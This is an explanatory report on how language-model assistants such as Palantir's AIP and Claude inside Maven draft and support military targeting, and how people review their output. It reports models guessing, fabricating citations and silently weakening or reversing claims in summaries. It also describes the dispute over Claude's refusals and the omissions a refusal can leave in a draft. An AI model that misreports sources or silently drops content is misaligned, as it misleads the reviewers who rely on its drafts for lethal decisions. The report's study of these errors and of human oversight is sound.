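# Language models in military targeting: how their recommendations are drafted, checked and approved

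## What the assistant drafts and where people review it

Military targeting means choosing what to act against in a conflict, and with what means. Staffs have long done this with maps, databases and written files. In the past few years, software companies have added language-model assistants, which let staff ask questions about intelligence data in ordinary language and get written answers. The answers come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text, the same technology that ChatGPT runs on. Palantir, a US data-analytics company, supplies such assistants through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which US forces use inside the Maven Smart System, their map-based software for intelligence and targeting. Scale AI sells another assistant, Donovan.

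The assistants summarize reports, rank targets, suggest plans and draft documents that a commander approves. A reviewer is anyone who must check or approve such a text before it is used, and may be an analyst, a lawyer or the commander.

### The targeting process

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the US version of the process. US commanders follow this doctrine unless exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. The process has six phases, and some of their steps can run at the same time.

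1. The commander sets objectives and guidance: which kinds of target come first, what criteria identify them, and who may validate them.
2. Staff develop targets. They start from a whole system, such as an air defence network or a fuel industry, and work down to single sites, asking how much each contributes to the system and how vulnerable it is.
3. Staff match means to targets. They compare lethal and nonlethal options and estimate the likely harm to civilians and civilian property.
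4. The commander decides, and subordinate commands assign forces, sensors and weapons.
5. Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the effects, and the findings feed the next round.

Most targets should come through deliberate targeting, which is planned ahead. Dynamic targeting is for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence in both, but accept that a dynamic target may go forward with less detail on file.

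Most of the text an assistant might draft belongs to phase 2, in which a site moves through a series of lists. It enters as a nomination once it meets basic criteria, and becomes a candidate after further development and a quality check. After validation it joins the joint target list, or the restricted target list if commanders have limited what forces may do to it. Components (the land, air, maritime and other commands under the joint commander) then nominate targets from these lists for a set period, and the commander approves a single prioritized list. Hospitals, schools, embassies of neutral states and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.

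In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the command has correctly understood what a site is and does. A separate validation board decides whether the target meets the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting is optional, and an unfavourable result does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets at high risk of mischaracterization or with a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. A target can therefore reach the validation board without any outside agency having checked the intelligence behind it. If the board accepts the description of the site without checking it, a false statement in that description can pass a properly conducted legal review.

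The most important part of that description is what the site does for the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. A building qualifies because of how it is used, which someone has to establish from reports. NATO's joint targeting doctrine defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create an effect. The United States has reserved the right to keep to its own doctrine in coalition operations.

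### The target package and its reviewers

A target package is the file on a proposed target. It covers the target's identity, location and function, the supporting intelligence, the expected civilian harm and the legal notes. US staffs keep it as an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages in a central store. They open the folder once someone identifies a potential target and add to it as they learn more about the target. The folder should also include any restrictions on a strike, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

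The more detailed rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), which divide targets into facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organizations and include a sample checklist for developing them. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* reported that the manual has commanders answer set questions when they select a target, including how the adversary is likely to react to its loss. Before vetting, a target's folder should also contain collateral damage considerations and a statement of intelligence gain and loss, meaning what a strike would reveal and what source of information it would destroy. A language model can fill in all of these fields with plausible sentences, so checking that a folder is complete now gives less evidence of human work than it once did.

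Several people see the package before a strike. Intelligence staff validate and prioritize the analysis, and trained and certified personnel normally estimate collateral damage. The staff judge advocate, the command's senior lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a civil affairs team advises on protecting civilians. A board or similar body validates the package, and the commander approves it. A command that has another organization produce its target intelligence is still responsible for whether the product meets its commander's requirements. The instruction predates today's assistants, but it would be odd if having software do the drafting reduced that responsibility.

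How much attention each package gets depends on how many people are available to read it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Some of that reduction must come from spending less time gathering data, which Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalls used to take 97 percent of staff time, leaving 3 percent for analysis. But a small cell also has fewer people to notice a mistake. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, describes where this could lead, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. Parts of the company's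 platform can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system makes the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. With that arrangement, one person's approval may have to replace checks by a whole chain of reviewers.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Suppose an officer types a question about the traffic at a warehouse over the past month. The model's training ended before last night's reports came in, so it cannot have learned them. Other software has to fetch documents from a store and give them to the model along with the question, a step called retrieval, so that the answer can draw on them and cite them.

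Palantir's *Retrieval context*, a page of the company's technical documentation, describes how AIP retrieves information for the model each time the user sends a message. The person who builds the chatbot chooses what it fetches: whole documents, the most relevant passages from them, or records from the Ontology, Palantir's store of data objects. To find relevant passages, the software uses semantic search, which converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The builder also sets how many passages to fetch, and Palantir's worked example returns five. With that setting, the model does not receive the sixth-closest passage, even if it reports that a patrol looked inside the warehouse and found it empty. For records, the model receives every property the software can print by default,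 but the builder can narrow the selection, which may leave out a field such as the date of a sighting.

The model then generates its answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of its instructions, the fetched passages, the question and the answer so far. The answer usually agrees with the passages because they make the right words likely. But generation by itself includes no step that compares the finished sentence with the sources. A statement or citation that the sources do not support is called a hallucination.

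The same process can produce citations. The Palantir interface displays a citation bubble if the model has written a citation in a particular format, and a builder who adds a custom search can have it return an instruction that prompts the model to do so. The bubble therefore shows only that the model wrote a reference, and a reviewer has to open the report to check whether it supports the sentence. AI News (2023) repeated Palantir's claim that every AIP response keeps links to the underlying records. Such links make the check quicker, but a reviewer still has to do it.

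A model can also call a tool by writing a short structured request, which other software carries out before returning the result to the model. The tools described in Palantir's *Tools* include data queries, functions, commands that trigger operations in other Palantir applications, and "actions", which edit the stored data. The builder chooses whether an action runs automatically or waits for the user to confirm it. An investigator will want to know this setting early, because an action that runs automatically can change a record before anyone has read the request.

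A language model that carries out a chain of such steps is an agent. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* notes that the company used to call all its chatbots "AIP Agents", so the word may not always have this meaning in its material. Users can also select "View reasoning" below a response to read the software's account of the steps behind it. It is hard to determine how far such text identifies what actually changed the answer.

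### Palantir's demonstration

In April 2023 Palantir released a video of AIP in an invented scenario in eastern Europe. It remains the most detailed public picture of how the parts of such a system might work together, although CSIS describes it as a notional illustration of capabilities that Palantir planned to build. Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* and AI News together describe the sequence of steps in the video.

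An operator receives an alert that military equipment has gathered in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces. He asks which enemy units are in the region, and AIP suggests a likely unit formation. He then asks for new imagery at a resolution of one metre or higher, and an MQ-9 Reaper drone takes pictures that show a T-80 tank. Next he asks for three courses of action, which are alternative plans put before a commander for reaching the same objective. AIP proposes an attack by F-16, by long-range artillery or by a ground team with Javelin anti-tank missiles, and sends the options up the chain of command. Afterwards the operator has AIP analyse the terrain, count a team's Javelins, assign jammers against enemy communications and summarize the plan.

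The demonstrations that Wired reviewed in March 2026 follow much the same steps. According to NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, the platform can now run on Claude, a far stronger model than the open-source ones of 2023. The chatbot suggests, based on patterns of equipment, that the unit could be an armoured battalion. The options are an airstrike, long-range artillery or a tactical ground team. In a 2025 demonstration, Claude also wrote an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone strike.

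Press accounts credit almost every step to "AIP" or "the AI", so they don't show who or what carries out each one, which matters to a reviewer. The table is inferred from Palantir's documentation and CSIS's account of Maven.

| Step | Language model | Other software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Probably no part | Computer vision finds and labels objects in imagery; an alert follows | Reads the alert |
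| Guess at the unit | Writes the guess | Retrieves records on equipment and known units | Judges whether it fits |
| Drone request | Turns the typed request into a tool call | Passes the tasking on; the drone sends pictures | Asks for the imagery and studies it |
| Three courses of action | Drafts the options | Supplies the positions and capabilities of forces; may rank the assets | Sends the options on; a commander chooses |
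| Preparation | Turns questions into queries; writes the summary | Counts missiles, works out routes, matches jammers to targets | Checks and approves |

The same wrong answer can have different sources. If the count of Javelins is wrong, the inventory may be out of date, or the model may have queried the wrong team. The source of a weapons ranking also needs checking, because Maven has its own recommendation algorithm, which proposes and ranks assets for a strike. The option listed first in a fluent paragraph may have been ranked first by that algorithm, or its position may reflect only how the language model worded the paragraph.

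Reviewers of the 2023 video noticed how little the human did. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* said the operator seemed merely to "nod along", and Palantir did not explain how it would prevent hallucination. Both remarks are fair, but a sales video is weak evidence of how a headquarters works. One of the operator's prompts also refers to "validated" communications targets, so somebody in the scenario had presumably validated them off screen. None of the press accounts mentions a lawyer or an estimate of civilian harm.

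### The older display, and two ways to misjudge a machine

Maven's users had scoring displays before they had the assistants, and they still have them. A scoring display shows a label, number, ranking or map track instead of an argument in prose. According to CSIS, Maven's computer-vision software places a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone imagery. The user selects the detection, sees which aircraft or guns are nearby, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

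The yellow box shows the user an object and its location. The user still has to work out what the object means, such as why a truck stops at that building at night. An assistant supplies that inference in prose. Prose has room for sources, doubts and rival explanations, which don't fit in a box, but it can also move from "trucks call at night" to "ammunition store" so smoothly that the reader doesn't notice the inference.

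The labels on the older display are also a machine's interpretations, which is why analysts have to validate them. The two interfaces now connect. In examples that Palantir published in March 2026, detections from other companies' software flow into Maven, where an assistant answers questions about them and recommends next steps. If computer vision mislabels a tractor as a rocket launcher, the assistant's paragraph can also call it a launcher, without the box that would remind readers that a classifier identified it. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but it gives figures for speed and staff numbers and none for how often the judgments were right.

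Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, even against contrary evidence. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook dangers that the machine did not flag. An officer makes the first mistake if they see one tank in the drone pictures and report an armoured battalion on the chatbot's advice, without asking for more evidence. The opposite fault, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgment, often after seeing the machine err. This can also kill people, for example if a reviewer rejects a correct warning that a building is a clinic. Reliance, or how often a reviewer follows the model's recommendations, is a poor measure of either fault unless we also know how often those recommendations were right.

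### An invented example: the warehouse

The following case is invented, down to the last detail. An officer asks an assistant whether a certain warehouse belongs on the target list. The assistant retrieves six reports and drafts a paragraph of twelve factual statements, one to a sentence, with a recommendation at the end:

> The warehouse stands beside the rail yard on the eastern edge of the town. It has four loading bays and a single gate. The haulage firm that owns it stopped commercial deliveries in March. Since then, covered trucks from an enemy supply regiment have called there on most nights. Each stays for about forty minutes, and the crews unload crates of the size used for artillery rockets. A guard post appeared at the gate in April, and uniformed men staff it day and night. A photograph shows rocket crates inside the building. No civilians work on the site after dark, and the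 nearest occupied house is 300 metres away. I recommend adding the warehouse to the target list as an ammunition store.

In the draft each sentence carries a citation, as follows.

| Report | What it is | Statements that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Analysis of satellite images | 1, 2, 8, 12 |
| B | Note on local businesses | 3 |
| C | Log of drone video | 4, 6, 7 |
| D | Summary of intercepted radio traffic | 5 |
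| E | Account from an informant | 9, 11 |
| F | Public social-media post with a photograph | 10 |

In the US process, this text would go into a target folder, and the warehouse would still have to pass validation before being added to the joint target list. The twelve statements are all worded with the same confidence, but some matter more than others. An error in the number of loading bays would change little. The claim that the building holds rockets rests mainly on the size of some crates in a drone video (statement 7) and a photograph that anyone could have posted (statement 10). Much of the estimate of civilian harm depends on statements 11 and 12, and statement 11 comes from a single informant.

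## Finding out which assistants are in use and for what

A lawyer who receives the warehouse paragraph needs to know which software wrote it in order to tell which tests of the software are relevant, which logs to ask for and whether a language model helped draft it. This can be hard to find out from outside a headquarters. "Maven" is the name of a whole platform, ChatGPT is used in at least two separate military settings, and much of what the public knows about either comes from anonymous sources.

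### What each kind of evidence can show

Four questions each need their own evidence: whether a force acquired the software, which network it runs on, what staff use it for, and whether its output affected a particular decision. The table ranks the usual evidence by how easily others can check it and hold someone accountable for it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
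|---|---|---|
| Contract or order | What a force bought, from whom and on what terms | Whether anyone uses it, and for which tasks |
| Official statement | The institution's position on a given date | Exceptions, definitions and classified uses |
| Named official | What one accountable person has seen, or wants known | How much they know at first hand, and what they stand to gain |
| Unnamed source | Practices that nobody will describe openly | How close the person was, and whether two reports rest on the same person |
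| Vendor demonstration | What the software can do with prepared data | Whether any force has it, and how it performs on real data |

The ranking does not hold for every question. In July 2025 the Pentagon made deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google to develop military uses of their models, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. Anthropic, which makes Claude, put the value of its contract at $200 million, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The deals don't show whether staff used Claude to rank targets or to search spreadsheets. An anonymous analyst who used the system is a better source on that point, even though nobody outside can question them.

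The network an assistant runs on is often a good clue to what it is used for. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", and Level 5 is the highest for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Intelligence on a target is usually classified, so an assistant approved only for Level 5 should not be handling most of a target package.

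It also helps to trace a claim to its source, because retellings can omit its caveats. In March 2026 a US defense official described to MIT Technology Review how generative AI might rank targets. Staff might give it a list of possible targets and ask it to prioritize them, considering factors such as where aircraft are, and people would then check the result. He neither confirmed nor denied that US forces were doing this. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* turned the same disclosure into an account of how generative AI "is being used" in the campaign against Iran. The official's remarks are fair evidence that someone in the department considers ranking a realistic use, but not that it was happening.

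### Assistants for office work

Scale AI, the vendor of Donovan, announced in May 2023 that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was putting the assistant on a classified network, and claimed this was a first for a language model. The announcement suggests that Donovan could work with intelligence, but does not show that anyone used it to build a target list.

Several of the assistants that followed were for desk work. In June 2024 the Air Force opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot named after the military's unclassified network, for tasks such as summarizing papers and drafting correspondence. The Army developed its own chatbot, CamoGPT, and also used Ask Sage, a commercial service that gives staff a choice of several companies' models. *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarizes reporting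 by MIT Technology Review that US forces also increasingly used chatbots for intelligence analysis and decision support during deployments.

The largest office system is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon announced in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It launched with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and, after months of security testing, ChatGPT, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). All three are approved at Impact Level 5. The Pentagon says the military version of ChatGPT supports unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project gave travel forms as an example.

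The official descriptions of GenAI.mil suggest administrative use, but "planning" is a vague word, and an unclassified tool could still draft a template or policy paper that a targeting staff later works from. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that members of the official's team may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. In an office with that rule, a paper without an AI label may still contain text written by a model.

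What GenAI.mil can do seems to vary by user. Another official complained to Vincent in September 2026 that the platform couldn't accept requests from other software, wasn't connected to the inbox and couldn't be used to build agents. The official claimed to finish in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. Yet in July the GenAI.mil task force had been training Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents. The sailors may have had tools that this official lacked, or they may have been trained before they had the tools. A reviewer should therefore ask what a particular user could do on a particular date, and not rely on what the platform is supposed to offer.

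### Language models inside Maven

The Pentagon also runs commercial models on classified systems, with different suppliers and security arrangements. The ChatGPT that helps with a travel form is a separate deployment from the one a Maven user consults. A reviewer may learn little about one from tests of the other, because the version, the instructions and the available documents can all differ.

Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage with computer vision. It now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). A reader told that "Maven recommended the site" therefore learns very little about which component did so. It could have been an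 image classifier, the algorithm that ranks weapons, a language model or a plain database query.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) dates Claude's addition to the platform to late 2024. This is consistent with Palantir and Anthropic's announcement in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to the US government through Amazon's cloud service. In June 2025 Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers designed to handle classified material (FedScoop, *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers*). Two officials told Albergotti (2025) that by that September Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work (*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*).

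The best evidence that Maven's users work with language models is a remark by Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. He told reporters in September 2026 that people on Maven had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending a switch he had helped bring about, so his judgment of the models' quality deserves some suspicion, but he had no obvious reason to invent the users' access to them.

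There is less good evidence of what the models do there. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Stanley is a named official describing a system in service, but he was speaking at its vendor's event. In Klare's account of the speech, he did not distinguish the language model's work from that of Maven's other software.

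Klare writes that commanders can use Claude and Maven together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the combined system can go through damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Klare gives no source for these claims, and the ranking could come partly from Maven's older algorithms.

The closest account of how approval documents are drafted comes from the BBC's unnamed sources, as retold by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. They said analysts used Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other large language models, which helped identify possible military targets. The technology also helped prepare one-page reports for superiors, and someone further up may read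 only that page. The account doesn't establish whether the models wrote whole pages or a few sentences, or what the superiors did with the reports.

Claude also helped build Maven, which is a separate role from answering questions inside it. Two people familiar with the matter told Military Times that Maven uses multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Such a workflow may keep running after Claude is removed, and it may never have sent Claude a question about a target. A workflow can also keep its old prompts but send them to a new model. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "uses Claude" alone which role is meant.

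NATO bought its own version of Maven, called Maven Smart System NATO, from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Its announcement listed language models among the system's applications. Although the announcement is good evidence of the purchase, it is weak evidence that NATO uses the models for any targeting task. Some US allies also use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, according to TVN24. A US reviewer may therefore have to trace a statement back to another country's report, and may not be able to see all the information behind it.

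### Reports of use in Venezuela and Iran

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that US forces had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report did not establish what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarizing documents to helping with the plan. That difference would matter a great deal to an investigator.

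Press accounts of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, go further. Reuters reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations during the conflict, according to Military Times. The BBC's sources, who included former defense officials and contractors, said it was used for research, analysis and intelligence gathering as well as in operations against Iran. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, is a repost of the BBC's account, and TVN24's report relies on the same interviews, so neither adds independent support. Reuters and the BBC appear to have reported separately, although some of the same people may have spoken to both.

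Commanders' public statements have been less specific. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said on 11 March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds. He wrote the same day that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military AI, opens with that statement. Cooper did not name a language model in either remark. His assurance about final decisions also does not cover the earlier steps, in which software may determine which sites a human considers.

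The pace of the campaign makes those earlier steps important. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of over 340 a day, including over 1,000 in the first 24 hours. These figures give a sense of how many files reviewers must have handled, but they can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on each file, because staff would have prepared many of the early targets in advance.

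### The dispute with Anthropic

During the same months, the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude. Anthropic's terms barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful uses". Earlier, in 2025, Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors for federal law enforcement, which angered some in the White House, according to Albergotti.

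Talks broke down on 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, and President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would exclude Anthropic. A source told Axios that Michael was still on the phone offering the company a deal when Hegseth posted the news (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' data, including location and browsing records.

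Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days. Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The statute in that case defines such a risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not meet that definition. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under a second statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained restrictions into Claude, regardless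 of its motives.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence in the appeal that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the department that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. A refusal can also leave an option or a section out of a draft. The commander won't know about the omission unless the staff keep a record of what they asked and what the model answered.

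Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former national security officials backed the company in a filing on 20 October. They argued that the Pentagon had decided first and supplied its reasons afterwards. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

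Accounts differ on when the department stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", and that about 90 percent of the wider move was complete. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk, for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude as recently as the week before, and that it was embedded in Maven.

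The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Michael acknowledged that some systems still had Claude in September, and the BBC's sources could have meant those when they described recent use. Their statement that Claude was part of Maven doesn't make clear when it was removed. However, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown analyst and former US defense official, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly. She spoke on the record, but as an outside expert. The official statement is good evidence that the department regarded the phase-out as complete in October, but it doesn't establish which model answered a question in Maven in, say, June.

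For a target drafted during those months, the reviewer needs a log that records the name and version of the model that wrote that answer. The change also means that a command that checked its assistant's summaries in January, when Claude was writing them, has to repeat the check on whatever replaced Claude.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Klare puts the toll at over 170. The strike has become the main example in arguments about AI and targeting. No published finding supports the idea that a chatbot chose the school, though people often cite the strike as if one had.

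The first official explanation was human error. On 11 March the New York Times quoted officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A preliminary Centcom assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had been converted to civilian use. According to Klare, the assessment also found that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he considered AI's role in the strike unclear.

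Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave a fuller account in September, on condition of anonymity. The United States had identified the site years earlier as a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A US analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database for targeting, so the old classification stayed in place. The site went into Maven under that classification, along with the other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day.

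The same officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. The order for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalize targets. Maven cut staff work on the proposed target lists from hours to several minutes.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, another possible check, did not review the site. Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it might not have caught the error.

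This account is compatible with the earlier one. A person's failure to update a record could be the original mistake, and others could have missed it because they trusted the software, which would be automation bias. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. But after the strike Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. That suggests the company thought such a check was useful and possible, though it does not show that users had a right to expect one in February.

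According to the Los Angeles Times, United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had breached its duty to take every feasible step to confirm the school was a military target, and they judged this worse than negligence. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding that does not depend on which software Centcom used.

None of these accounts names a language model, and "the AI in Maven" could refer to one or to ordinary queries and a ranking algorithm. Claude was in Maven by late 2024, and sources for Reuters and the BBC say it was used in the Iran campaign, so a model may have handled the Minab record at some point. It is equally possible that the site moved from the database to the recommended list without one.

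The Pentagon has not published its investigation. In September, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, while the department maintained that it was still under way. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth told staff in October that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it in November. The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The Straits Times credits the findings about old imagery and over-reliance on AI to Bloomberg News, and its wording closely matches parts of the Los Angeles Times article. The two probably carry the same newsroom's reporting,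 so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

To find out what part, if any, a language model played, investigators would need Maven's logs from before the strike. Those should show whether anyone asked a model about the site, which records were retrieved for it, what it wrote and who read it. The 2019 remarks were kept in a separate system. If an assistant could search only the main database, it would have found the site listed as a military compound, and its draft could have repeated that with every citation accurate.

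## Checking a summary against the reports it cites

Comparing a draft summary with the reports it cites catches errors the summary introduced, but it can't expose an outdated record like the one in the Minab case. The comparison takes little knowledge of weapons or law, but the reviewer needs access to the reports and time to read them.

### Why models make unsupported statements

When the six reports a model has been given don't answer a question, the model often fails to say so. One reason is the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing can then only help a model's score. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten widely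 used tests they examined work this way. They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues argue that retrieval doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better on tests than no answer when the search fails to find a clear one. If no report says who guards the warehouse at night, a model developed to do well on these tests may make up an answer. The argument is theoretical, so a reviewer can't use it to estimate how many of the errors in a summary come from guessing.

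Retrieval also causes errors of its own. Semantic search finds passages that resemble the question, which may not answer it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe a legal research tool that answered a question with a standard the US Supreme Court had already overruled. A search of intelligence reports could make the same error if last year's assessment of a building resembles the question more closely than last week's. Another legal tool, given a question with a false premise about a judge's position in a case, answered as if the premise were true and added more false details. The same could happen if an officer asks "Which regiment keeps its rockets in the warehouse?" when the warehouse holds no rockets.

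Models can also mix up similar things. If a haulage firm owns two depots, a summary may attribute a fact about one to the other. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found this kind of error in summaries that human raters had passed, along with overstatements and claims credited to the wrong person.

Summaries also easily lose expressions of doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that a cause is training models on people's ratings of answers, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

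A model can also add doubt that the source doesn't contain. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of short documents and had 22 versions of language models summarize them. The documents in each pair differed only in their main claim. One claim agreed with what models learn in training, and the other contradicted it. The models' summaries of the contradicting documents were less faithful by 4 to 32 percentage points. Some models weakened "confirmed" to "claims", some refused the task, and some reversed the claim without indicating it. Changing the instructions did not solve the problem.

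These were civilian documents, and many of the contradicting claims were false. The gap was small on subjects where the models had no strong prior, so a report about an obscure warehouse is probably fairly safe, but a report that a well-known clinic has closed may be less safe because it conflicts with years of published text.

### The errors a reviewer meets

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that do not exist from real sources that do not support the claim. A reviewer of a target package needs a few more categories, because each kind of error requires a different check.

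| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The draft cites a report number that is not in the store | Look up the number |
| Real source that does not support the statement | The report covers the right building but never mentions crates | Find the exact words behind the statement |
| Lost caveat | "Possibly" becomes "is", or an informant's claim becomes a fact | Compare the words of certainty and attribution |
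| Wrong date or place | The date of the report becomes the date of the event | Check each name, date and location |
| Omitted contrary reporting | Nobody mentions the patrol that found the building empty | Read the rest of each cited report and search the store again |

A false citation is easiest to expose when the whole source is invented, and harder when the document is real but the cited passage is not. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, a legal tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

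Omission is the hardest error to see, because every citation in the draft may be correct. Researchers have also measured it less. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs from models that summarized clinical trials. The outputs averaged 2.71 for selective reporting and 2.29 for factual accuracy, on a scale where 3 means fully faithful. This is weak evidence that omission is the smaller problem, because the study used one annotator and few cases.

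### How often the errors occur

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Significant sourcing problems, such as a citation that did not support the claim, affected 31 percent of answers, and significant inaccuracies affected 20 percent. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with such problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the other assistants.

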